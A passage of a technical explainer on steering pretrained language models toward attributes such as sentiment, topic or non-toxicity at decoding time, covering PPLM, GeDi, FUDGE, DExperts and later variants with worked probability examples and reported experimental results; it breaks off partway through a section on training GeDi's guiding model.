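# Steering pretrained language models toward chosen attributes at decoding time: PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and related methods

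## Conditioning a pretrained language model on an attribute

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone or a scientific topic. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has no setting for tone or topic. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides control methods into those that act during training and those that act at inference, when the trained model is producing text. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published several methods that act while the model is selecting each word. These decoding-time methods leave the weights of the pretrained model, here called the base model,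 unchanged.

### From scores to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each step, the model reads the prefix (the text so far, including the user's prompt) and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, suppose the prefix is "The film was" and only three tokens can follow, "great", "fine" and "awful", with logits of 0, 0.92 and 0.41. Their exponentials are about 1, 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 5, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and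 runs the model again.

The method of picking each token matters a good deal. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tried the obvious methods on GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced that February. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text got stuck in loops, in one case on the name of a Mexican university. Sampling tokens according to their full probabilities produced incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable alone but together likely enough to turn up often and derail the passage.

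Decoders usually avoid this problem by cutting off the tail of the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, often 0.9, so the set is larger when more words would fit. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why truncation works, showing that cutting at a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

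If truncation comes first, it can also remove words that steering would make more likely. In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 removes "great", the most positive candidate word, and no later adjustment toward positive text can bring it back.

Researchers mostly use perplexity to measure fluency automatically. A scoring model, usually not the one that wrote the text, assigns a probability to each token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token received a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would be 20, as though each step were a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually read lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, although text that repeats itself also has low perplexity.

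### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The base model supplies p(x), the probability of a text in general. The user wants p(x|a), the probability of the text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

Since p(a) is the same for every text, p(x|a) is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x). Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, borrowed this formula from work on image generation and based their method, PPLM, on it. The formula is useful because the two factors can come from separate models. A large base model that has already been trained provides p(x), and an attribute classifier, which estimates how likely a given text is to have the attribute, provides p(a|x). The classifier can be very small. PPLM's had about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, while the version of GPT-2 it steered had 345 million.

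The same rule holds one token at a time, which is the form that Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wrote out:

p(next token | prefix, a) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · p(a | prefix + next token)

Suppose the attribute is positivity, and the classifier gives "The film was great" a 0.9 probability of being positive, "The film was fine" 0.5, and "The film was awful" 0.1.

| Next token | Base model | Classifier | Product | After renormalising |
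|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The probability of "great" has nearly doubled, and "awful" has lost more than three quarters of its probability. "Fine" is still the most likely word, because conditioning reweights the base model's probabilities rather than replacing them. Making "great" the most likely word requires a stronger adjustment than Bayes' rule gives, and most of the later methods include a parameter for this. The products sum to 0.46, which is p(a) for this prefix. If the classifier is right, 46 percent of the base model's continuations from here would be positive without any steering.

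### Why the exact solution is costly

Nobody can fill in such a table for whole texts. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens gives about 10⁸⁶ possible 20-token continuations, and renormalising means summing over all of them.

Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The base model writes a complete text, the classifier scores it, and the program either keeps the text, with probability p(a|x), or discards it and starts again. If the classifier is accurate, the kept texts follow p(x|a) exactly. Each kept text takes an average of 1/p(a) attempts, which is about two in the film example and a thousand for an attribute that one text in a thousand has. Yang and Klein call the procedure trivial in principle but potentially "highly inefficient in practice". Their own tests include an extreme case, in which unsteered GPT-2 completed 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and never produced a second line that scanned,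 rhymed and ended a sentence.

Dathathri and colleagues tested a method closely related to rejection sampling, in which the program draws several samples and keeps the one the classifier ranks highest. Human judges found 11.1 percent of single unsteered samples to be on the requested topic, and picking the best of several raised this only to 15.8 percent. For sentiment, the same method raised accuracy from 19.3 to 41.5 percent. Selection can only find text that the base model already generates reasonably often, and they explain the larger gain by saying that a sentence with the right sentiment is fairly likely to come up by chance.

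Steering token by token avoids generating complete texts and then discarding them, but it requires p(a | prefix). This is the probability that the completed text will have the attribute, averaged over the base model's possible continuations, rather than the probability that the prefix already has it. A classifier trained only on complete reviews has not been trained to estimate this. For example, "I expected to hate this film" looks negative but quite often begins a very positive review.

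Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) had already run into this problem in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*. They therefore trained most of their scoring models on prefixes. They applied one model, a contradiction detector, only to complete sentences, because the end of a sentence can reverse the result. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves a related result for reward models, which learn to score text from people's preferences between pairs of answers. A reward model trained only on full sequences may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, which suits a search for the single highest-scoring text. But nearly every prefix has some cheerful ending, so this score would not give p(x|a), which requires an average over completions.

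Guiding generation with an ordinary classifier is also slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that the classifier has to examine each candidate token separately, so a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens requires 20,000 classifier runs for every token written.

### The alternatives in 2019

The standard method was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on text that has the attribute. Each attribute needs another round of training and usually a new copy of the model. The model also learns more than the attribute, because the new examples differ from the original training text in many other ways. Yang and Klein stress how hard it is to separate the attribute from these other differences. By 2021, when models had reached 175 billion parameters and more, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, described retraining as increasingly infeasible for most researchers.

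In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) pretrained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular section of Reddit. The model therefore directly learned p(x|c), the probability of a text x given its code c. Given the opening "A knife", it wrote about a scream and sobbing with the code for horror stories, and about a tool that "does the job well", rated 4.0, with the code for reviews.

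CTRL conditions on the attribute exactly, without a classifier or approximation at decoding time, and it produced good text. But its more than 50 control codes came from labels already in the data, and adding a new one required more training. The original run took about two weeks on 256 TPU cores. Krause and colleagues add that control codes are less useful for specifying what a model should *not* write, because avoiding toxicity is not a matter of choosing a source.

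Weighted decoding was the approach closest to what came next. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry generator whose users moved sliders for style. To the log-probability of each candidate word w the program added a weighted sum of features:

score(w) = log p(w | prefix) + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(w)

One feature marked words on a list of curses, and another gave each word's sentiment from a dictionary. If the only feature were log p(a | prefix + w), with a weight of 1, the formula would be Bayes' rule in logarithms. Word lists approximate that quantity crudely because they ignore how the sentence is likely to continue.

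High weights exposed the method's crudeness. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a chatbot for using rarer words. When its partner mentioned studying law, the unweighted model replied that it sounded like a lot of fun. A weight of 3 added a sensible question about how long the partner had been studying. At 7 the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was mostly a string of unrelated rare tokens. Rewarding question words could produce "What???????", while penalising them discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Training the model on labelled examples kept its replies well formed but gave weaker control over some attributes, and the model barely learned to keep replies related to its partner's last message.

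Weighted decoding sometimes improved the text. In the same study, moderate weights made the chatbot more engaging to human judges. The 2018 system with prefix-trained scorers also beat its own base model, with judges preferring its continuations of novels 47 percent of the time and the base model's 32 percent. Those systems aimed at better writing in general, though, a goal compatible with fluency. When Dathathri and colleagues used weighted decoding to impose a sentiment, the text stayed fluent (3.67 on a five-point scale, against 3.54 for unsteered GPT-2), but only 18.9 percent of samples had the requested sentiment, no better than without steering. Topic control worked better, at 35.7 percent. A weight could be too low to steer the text or high enough to ruin it, and the useful range in between varied from one example to the next.

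### Why detoxification became the main test

The first PPLM experiments mostly controlled topic and sentiment, with a brief experiment on toxicity. Within two years toxicity had become the standard test, largely because it mattered in practice. Models trained on web pages learn to reproduce the abuse those pages contain, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) showed that harmless prompts could trigger it. The paper also released 100,000 prompts, which gave researchers a common test when combined with an existing automatic toxicity scorer. Training data was plentiful too, because a public competition had released well over a million comments with human toxicity labels.

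A list of banned words is also not enough to prevent toxic text, because ordinary words can be harmful in context. Liu and colleagues give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" would be a dangerous next word. Rejection sampling discards fewer samples here than for a rare topic, since most continuations of a harmless prompt are acceptable. However, *GLaM* (2021), which describes Google's large model of that name and uses the same prompts, judges that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be very problematic for applications.

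### Four places to intervene

A method that leaves the weights fixed can act at four points. One is the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the prefix before it produces the logits. PPLM changes these, so it needs access to the inside of the model. Another is the next-token probabilities, which GeDi and FUDGE multiply by a classifier's estimates, as in the film example. These two methods need only the model's outputs.

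DExperts adds and subtracts the logits of several language models. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities and renormalising, so the arithmetic is nearly the same as in GeDi and FUDGE, but the signal comes from the difference between a small model trained on wanted text and another trained on unwanted text. The last option is to score complete drafts with an energy function (lower is better) and revise them until the score improves. This avoids judging unfinished sentences, but the search is again over the 10⁸⁶ candidates.

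## PPLM: changing the model's activations with classifier gradients

PPLM steers GPT-2 by editing the numbers the model stores about the text so far. GPT-2 is a transformer, so each of its layers computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, each layer compares the current position with the keys of the earlier tokens to decide how much weight each token gets, then takes the weighted average of their values. These keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so programs cache them instead of recomputing them. Dathathri and colleagues write this cache as H_t, where t is the current position. In the version of GPT-2 they used, it holds about 49,000 numbers per token.

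Earlier text can influence later predictions only through the cache, which makes it a natural place to intervene. A change to H_t affects the next token and everything after it, as though the earlier text had been slightly different. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

### One generation step

For every token it writes, PPLM goes through the following steps:

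1. The model processes the latest token together with H_t and computes probabilities for the next one.
2. The attribute model uses this output to estimate log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text has the attribute.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for each number in the cache, how quickly log p(a|x) would rise or fall if that number changed.
4. The program adds a small step in the direction of the gradient to ΔH_t, a correction that starts at zero. It repeats steps 1 to 4 between three and ten times.
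5. The model runs once more with the corrected cache, H_t + ΔH_t, and the program draws the next token from the new probabilities.

The update in step 4 is:

ΔH_t ← ΔH_t + α · ∇ log p(a | H_t + ΔH_t) / ‖∇ log p(a | H_t + ΔH_t)‖^γ

The step size α sets the strength of control. When α is zero, the output is that of ordinary GPT-2. The denominator is the gradient's length raised to the power γ, which the program computes separately for each layer. With γ = 1, the setting used for sentiment, every step has length α regardless of the gradient's length.

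PPLM uses the same kind of backward pass that adjusts a model's weights during training, but it adjusts the cache and leaves the weights fixed. It computes a new correction for each token, unlike later methods that add fixed steering vectors to activations. These repeated passes make PPLM slow.

The idea for PPLM came from an image generator that used approximate Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the results follow a target distribution. PPLM's update has no noise term, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. The update therefore pushes text toward the attribute but doesn't guarantee that the output follows p(x|a), the distribution defined by Bayes' rule.

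### Two kinds of attribute model

The simpler attribute model is a bag of words, meaning a list of words associated with a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log (p(w₁ | prefix) + p(w₂ | prefix) + … + p(w_k | prefix))

The science list has 48 words, including "atom", "laws" and "experiment". If their combined probability is 0.02, the updates change the cache to raise that total. The method needs only the list and no training data.

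Raising the probability of listed words also brings in related words. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Yang, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Plug-in Language Model*, measured this by counting words from a second list held out from the methods. Unsteered GPT-2 produced an average of 0.44 distinct listed words and 0.37 held-out words per text. PPLM produced 2.58 and 0.69, so most of the increase was in listed words, but held-out words nearly doubled. FUDGE, which changes only the output probabilities, reached 0.70 held-out words, so the effect does not require editing the cache.

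A word list cannot distinguish between the senses of a word. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the model toward the topic of space with the prompt "The pizza", it wrote about a restaurant with seating space and ended with "according to space listings on the space site space.space".

The other attribute model is a single-layer classifier. It takes the average of the language model's final hidden states (the vectors from which the language model computes its logits) over all the tokens of a text, and outputs a probability for each class. The sentiment classifier was trained on film-review sentences with five grades from very negative to very positive.

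The gradient is easy to compute for the word list, because the total probability of the listed words changes smoothly with the cache. It is harder for the classifier, which takes as input the hidden state that follows the next token. That state depends on which token the program samples. A tiny change to the cache usually leaves the token the same and occasionally swaps it for another, so the gradient can't pass through the sampling step.

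PPLM gets around this by feeding the model a blend of words. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it as input. Instead of choosing one token, the program averages all the embeddings, weighted by probability. For the film example in the previous section, the blend would be:

0.2 · e(great) + 0.5 · e(fine) + 0.3 · e(awful)

If a change to the cache raises "great" to 0.21, the blend moves slightly toward e(great), which changes the next hidden state and the classifier's estimate. The gradient can therefore run from the classifier through the blend to the cache. This is an approximation, because the model's response to a mixture of three words is not the average of its responses to each. Dathathri and colleagues accepted the resulting bias because the two standard alternatives, REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, would have converged more slowly. The program uses the blend only to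 compute gradients and still adds a real token to the text.

PPLM shifts the whole distribution over next tokens. Its developers could have selected the token the classifier scored highest, but they expected this to make the text less varied and possibly repetitive.

Each attribute model supplies a gradient, so users can combine several attributes at different strengths. One set of samples combines winter, politics and kitchens with positive sentiment. Following the gradient in the opposite direction moves text away from an attribute, and PPLM uses a toxicity classifier this way to reduce toxic output.

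### Keeping the text fluent

Unconstrained updates produce what Dathathri and colleagues call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". Researchers first found such examples in image recognition, where a classifier can confidently label a pattern that looks like noise to a person. The equivalent in text is a string of words that the classifier scores as highly positive but that no one would write. The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, so its scores mean little for text that doesn't resemble them.

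PPLM has two safeguards against this, both of which use the unmodified GPT-2. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new next-token distribution and the original one. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. PPLM includes this penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, in the objective whose gradient it computes, so each update balances strengthening the attribute against staying close to GPT-2's original distribution.

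The other safeguard acts after the updates. The program multiplies the modified probabilities p̃ by the original probabilities p, each raised to a power, and rescales the result to sum to 1:

p_final ∝ p̃^γ_gm · p^(1 − γ_gm)

This is a weighted geometric mean, and values of γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. The effect is fairly mild. If GPT-2 gives a token a one-in-a-million chance and the updates raise it to 10 percent, the token still has about a 3 percent chance before rescaling when γ_gm is 0.9. The PPLM experiments kept both safeguards on, so it is not clear how much each contributes.

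Even with the safeguards, too large a step size ruins the text. Dathathri and colleagues gave PPLM the prompt "The potato" and the science list at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.01, the setting for most topics, the continuation cited researchers from Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it soon just repeated the word "experiment". At 0.03, one sample was fluent and another began repeating "science", so there was no sharp threshold.

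They made three further adjustments for word lists. The program edits only the last five tokens in the cache, which gave more fluent passages than editing all of it. It also divides each gradient by the largest gradient norm so far. This makes the updates smaller when a listed word is unlikely to fit, because the goal is for a topic word to appear at least once, not at every position. Finally, the program can stop updating after the first 20 tokens, which eliminated the repetition in their examples.

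### What the updates and reranking each contributed

PPLM also uses its attribute model to rank finished samples. It generates ten, discards the repetitive ones and keeps the highest scoring. To separate the effect of ranking from that of the updates, Dathathri and colleagues tested GPT-2 with neither, with each alone and with both. They generated 420 samples per version for seven topics and 90 per version for sentiment. Annotators compared the samples in pairs without knowing which version had produced them, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

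| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Correct sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the average improvement came from the updates, and fluency fell only slightly. Results varied widely by topic, however, and with both components, 69.4 percent of the politics samples were on topic, compared with 27.2 percent of the military ones.

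For sentiment, reranking alone did as well as the updates alone. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to the right sentiment often coming up by chance. That explanation fits negative sentiment, which 34.8 percent of unsteered samples already had, better than it fits positive sentiment. Only 3.7 percent of unsteered samples were positive, a lower rate than for on-topic text, yet reranking raised this to 28.1 percent.

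Two other differences between the experiments probably matter. The program kept the best one of ten samples for sentiment but the best three for topics, which is a weaker filter. The word list may also be poor at recognising on-topic text, even though it can push a model toward a topic. Given how often GPT-2 wrote on-topic text unaided, perfect selection of three samples in ten would have left roughly a third of the kept samples on topic, about twice the share the word list achieved.

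For sentiment, the updates alone lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, perhaps because the sentiment setting takes ten steps of size 0.03, while the topic setting takes three of size 0.01. Perplexity did not reflect this drop, at 41.8 with the updates alone and 42.1 for unsteered GPT-2. Adding reranking raised fluency to 3.29 and nearly doubled the share of samples with the right sentiment. It seems that the updates made good samples more common but spoiled many others, and that the ranking and the repetition filter removed some of the spoiled ones.

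A smaller experiment on clickbait was less favourable. Annotators judged 36.3 percent of unsteered samples to be clickbait, compared with 33.3 percent with the updates alone, 48.9 percent with reranking alone and 60.7 percent with both. The updates did not help on their own, so the case for using PPLM with classifier-based attributes depends on combining the updates with reranking, which requires generating ten samples by an already slow method.

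With both components on, PPLM roughly matched CTRL, which has more than four times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, PPLM scored higher on topic (56.0 percent to 50.0) and lower on sentiment (70.0 to 76.7). CTRL had no matching code for two of the seven topics, military and space, whereas PPLM needed only a list of words for each topic. On positive sentiment, 84.4 percent of PPLM's samples were positive, compared with 13.3 percent (26.7 in the paper's appendix) for a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write positively.

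Dathathri and colleagues also conclude that changing activations works better than reweighting the output, because PPLM beat weighted decoding overall. Their baseline gives only weak support for this conclusion. For sentiment, their weighted decoder applied Bayes' rule with no parameter to increase the classifier's influence. For topics, it multiplied the probability of each listed word by eleven, and it still scored higher than PPLM on two of the seven topics, legal and military. GeDi and FUDGE later reweighted the output with classifiers better suited to the task.

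### Distilling PPLM into a faster model

PPLM repeats its gradient computation for every token it generates, even when the attribute never changes. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) avoided this during generation by training adapters in advance. An adapter is a small network that sits after each layer of the model and adjusts that layer's output. To create the training data, they applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, and had it write replies with a given attribute, such as a positive tone or a focus on sport. The original weights stay fixed, and each attribute adds less than 1.5 percent to the number of parameters.

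The adapters outperformed PPLM, which had generated their training data. An independent classifier found the requested attribute in 70.0 percent of the adapters' replies, compared with 49.5 percent of PPLM's. The adapters also had lower perplexity, at 41.6 against 45.9. Human judges rated them ahead of PPLM on the attribute but found no significant difference between the methods in how human the replies seemed. Generation took 0.123 seconds per token with the adapters and 148.5 seconds with PPLM on the same graphics card.

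Part of the gain probably comes from selecting twice. Every method in the study generated ten replies and kept the one its attribute classifier scored highest, so the adapters were trained on PPLM's best replies and then had their own replies selected the same way. The classifier used for selection gave the adapters 96.5 percent and PPLM 73.3 percent, in both cases more than 20 points higher than the independent classifier did.

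The adapters' replies were also less varied. Madotto and colleagues read 200 of them and kept finding the same few words, such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" in negative replies. After a speaker described putting up a Christmas tree with colourful lights, the negative adapter produced "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." PPLM replied to the same message with a mild complaint that LEDs always seem to fail. Adapters are also less flexible than PPLM, because each new attribute requires generating a new set of replies and training on them.

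In *Plug and Play with Prompts*, Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained before generation rather than during it, but they trained prompt embeddings, which are vectors that the model receives as if they were extra words in the prompt. They used a small language model as the discriminator during training.

### Steering only where the attribute fits

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, traced the damage from strong steering to positions where the attribute doesn't naturally fit. In one example, PPLM was generating text about potatoes with strong steering toward the military word list. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely continuations included "vegetables" and "crops", but PPLM's top candidate was "war". The text went on to call the potato a weapon and ended in "war war for war".

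Their method, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that changes the strength from one position to the next:

p(next token | prefix) · p(a | prefix)^(λ · f)

λ is the overall control strength, and f is the regulator's output. In the simpler version, f is the total probability that the unsteered model gives to attribute words, divided by a fixed threshold. If the model is already fairly likely to use a military word, f is above 1 and strengthens the push. If military words are very unlikely, f is close to zero and the unsteered model decides almost alone. The reduction in PPLM's updates where a listed word is unlikely follows similar reasoning, and CAT-PAW extends it to other methods. For toxicity the regulator has a different purpose, since it strengthens the push when the model is about to use a toxic word.

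Gu and colleagues tested positive sentiment on two difficult prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", at a range of strengths. Every ten-point increase in a classifier's positivity score came with a rise in perplexity of about 14 points with plain PPLM and about 6 with the simple regulator. With the regulator, average perplexity fell from 40.7 to 28.3 at almost the same positivity, and human fluency ratings at each method's best setting rose from 2.73 to 3.03. A regulator they trained on product reviews was no better overall than the simple one.

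Control remained weak. On a scale from −1 (conflicts with the attribute) to 1 (highly consistent with it), human judges gave PPLM 0.04 at its best setting and 0.10 with the regulator. The positivity classifier had scored the same two sets at 53 and 58 percent. The simple regulator also depends on word lists, and it handled ambiguous entries such as "tank" and "company" poorly. Gu and colleagues note that it cannot handle an attribute like clickbait, which no list of words captures.

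### Looking further ahead and removing the backward pass

PPLM's classifier has to take GPT-2's hidden states as input. That rules out the many ready-made sentiment and toxicity classifiers that accept only text, and a new base model needs a new classifier. PiLM, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this restriction with reinforcement learning. From the current prefix, the program samples 100 continuations of ten tokens each and scores them with any tool that accepts text, with a penalty for high perplexity. It then changes the cache so that high-scoring continuations become more likely:

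change to the cache ∝ average over samples of [score · ∇ log p(continuation)]

PiLM passes the gradient only through the language model, so the scoring tool can be a black box. It updates the cache once every ten tokens rather than at every token.

Scoring longer continuations made the text much more fluent. When Yang and colleagues used single-token continuations, steering always succeeded according to their classifier, but perplexity was 125. With five tokens, steering succeeded 95 percent of the time and perplexity was 12.9. PPLM's classifier also scores only one token ahead, which may be one reason its sentiment updates damage the text, although its KL penalty and geometric mean limit the damage.

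The reinforcement-learning version still needs backward passes. To remove them, Yang and colleagues recorded the cache before and after many updates and trained a two-layer regression network, the Controller, to predict the updated cache from the original. The Controller replaces the whole update at generation time. Generating fifty tokens took 2.2 seconds with the Controller, compared with 1.4 for plain GPT-2 and 60.6 for PPLM.

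The Controller gave slightly lower perplexity than the updates it had learned to imitate. In *Plug-in Language Model*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Yang (2023) suggests this is because individual updates can push the cache into regions where the model rarely produces fluent text, whereas fitting one smooth function to many updates averages out the extremes.

PiLM was well ahead of PPLM on sentiment when an automatic classifier judged the texts. The reinforcement-learning version succeeded on 99 percent of positive and 97 percent of negative texts, the Controller on 93 and 98 percent, and PPLM on 79 and 58 percent. People saw much less difference. Asked which of two texts better matched the requested sentiment, they chose the reinforcement-learning version 34 percent of the time and PPLM 33 percent, and called the rest ties. The Controller did somewhat better, with 42 percent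 to PPLM's 32.

Yang and colleagues also tried PiLM on LLaMA2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as their GPT-2. The reinforcement-learning version still worked, but the Controller raised negative sentiment only from 43 to 53 percent. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B reached 97 percent for positive text and 95 percent for negative text through a prompt alone that asked for the sentiment. Adding PiLM's reinforcement-learning updates to this prompt raised these scores to 100 and 98 percent.

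## GeDi: scoring every next token with a class-conditional language model

Guiding generation with an ordinary classifier takes one run per candidate token, or 50,257 runs per generated token with GPT-2's vocabulary. BERT, a popular model for classification, requires even more computation because it processes text in both directions, so adding a token means recomputing its representations of all the earlier ones.

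Krause and colleagues avoided this with GeDi (short for "generative discriminator"), which uses a language model as the classifier. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token in a single run, so the candidates don't have to be fed in one by one. GeDi's model is class-conditional, meaning that it writes text of a labelled class when given a code for that class, as CTRL does. At each step, GeDi runs this model twice on the same prefix, once with the code for the wanted class and once with the code for the unwanted class. Comparing the two sets of probabilities classifies the whole vocabulary at once. The guiding model had 345 million parameters and the base model, GPT2-XL, had 1.5 billion, so the guidance added only moderately to the running time.

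### Classifying text with a language model

A class-conditional model can classify text that it didn't write. The program runs the text through the model with each code and checks which makes the text more probable. In an example from Krause and colleagues, the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" has an average negative log-probability of 2.4 per token with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one. The sentence has eight tokens, so the total difference is 4, which makes the sentence e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under the positive code. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 98 percent probability that the sentence is positive.

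GeDi applies the same rule to unfinished text. Let c be the wanted code, c̄ the unwanted code, and x₁…x_t the prefix with a candidate token at the end:

P(c | x₁…x_t) = P(c) · P(x₁…x_t | c) / [P(c) · P(x₁…x_t | c) + P(c̄) · P(x₁…x_t | c̄)]

The program already has the probabilities of the earlier tokens, so at each step it only has to compute the two distributions for the next token and do simple arithmetic on them.

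In theory, this also deals with the problem of judging unfinished sentences. The probability a language model assigns to a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of every way of finishing it. "I expected to hate this film" can therefore count as mildly positive if enough favourable reviews in the training data begin that way. However, these probabilities are learned from the labelled data, and the base model may finish the same sentence differently.

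### Why the film-review bias cancels

Suppose the class-conditional model learned from film reviews, and the prefix is again "The film was". The model has one candidate that the base model in the earlier example did not have, "cinematic", because reviewers use that word often.

| Next token | Wanted code | Unwanted code | Class probability | Base model | Steered, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
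| great | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| awful | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| cinematic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With equal priors and no scaling, the class probability for "great" is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.03), or 0.9. "Cinematic" is equally likely under the wanted and unwanted codes, so its class probability is 0.5, the same as for "fine". GeDi therefore treats it as neutral, and whether it is chosen depends on the base model. Sampling directly from the small model under the wanted code would instead produce "cinematic" most often, because it is the most likely word under that code.

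The small model therefore affects the output only where its two codes give a word different probabilities. A model that learned sentiment from film reviews can guide text about other subjects, because words equally likely in good and bad reviews cancel out. But if favourable reviews mention awards more often than hostile ones do, GeDi will push text toward awards, whatever the subject.

### Long prefixes

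Plain Bayes' rule does little to separate candidate tokens once the text gets long. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens written so far was 1.5 times as likely under the wanted code as under the unwanted one. The odds that the text is positive are then about 3,300 to 1. Adding "awful", which is nine times as likely under the unwanted code, only reduces them to about 370 to 1. The class probability is 0.997 for "awful" and above 0.9999 for "great", so multiplying by it barely affects the choice between them. Krause and colleagues found in practice that, late in a text, class probabilities were close to 1, or close to 0, for every candidate.

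They dealt with it by dividing the evidence by the length of the text, t, and multiplying it by a scale α that the model learns during training:

P(c | x₁…x_t) = P(c) · P(x₁…x_t | c)^(α/t) / Σ P(c′) · P(x₁…x_t | c′)^(α/t)

The sum in the denominator runs over the two codes. If α were 1, the probability that "It was amazing, I loved it!" is positive would fall from 98 percent to 62 percent. A larger α reverses some of that drop. Neither change follows from Bayes' rule, and the result is better thought of as a score for the average token than as the probability that the whole text is positive.

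### Steering harder than Bayes' rule

GeDi combines the class probability with the base model's prediction in what Krause and colleagues call a weighted posterior:

P_w(x_t | prefix, c) ∝ P_LM(x_t | prefix) · P(c | x₁…x_t)^ω

P_LM is the base model's probability, and ω is the control strength. With ω = 1 and the class probabilities from the table, the formula is the same calculation as in the first section, where "fine" remained more likely than "great". Setting ω to 2 squares the class probability, which raises "great" to about 0.56, ahead of "fine" at about 0.43.

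The experiments used ω = 30. Applied directly to the table, this would leave less than a one in ten million chance of any word other than "great". Length normalisation makes the effect much weaker. If α is 1 and the earlier tokens were neutral, the class probability of "great" at the twentieth token is only 0.53, and raising it to the power of 30 gives final probabilities of about 0.64 for "great", 0.32 for "fine" and 0.04 for "awful". At the hundredth token they are 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22, which is fairly close to the base model's prediction. The same ω therefore steers a short text much more strongly than a long one, and its value can't be compared directly with the control strength in other methods.

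GeDi then filters the candidate tokens. It ranks them by class probability and keeps them from the top down until the kept tokens hold at least 1 − ρ of the probability in the weighted posterior. It also keeps every token whose class probability exceeds a threshold τ, since there is little reason to remove a token that almost certainly fits the desired class. All other tokens get a probability of zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1.

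The settings were ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. With the numbers in the table, "great" passes the threshold but holds only 0.56 of the probability, short of the required 0.8, so the filter also keeps "fine" and drops "awful". The filter resembles nucleus sampling, except that it ranks tokens by how well they fit the class rather than by how likely they are to come next.

Bayes' rule gives only the class probability without length scaling and its product with the base model's probability at ω = 1. The length normalisation, the learned scale, the larger ω and the filter are heuristics that worked in tests. Krause and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the exact recipe less important than having a class probability for every candidate token, because there are many ways to use one.

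### Training the guiding model

The usual way to train a class-conditional model is to have it predict each word of a labelled text from the preceding words and the code. This is the generative loss, L_g. For a text of T tokens with the correct code c, it is:

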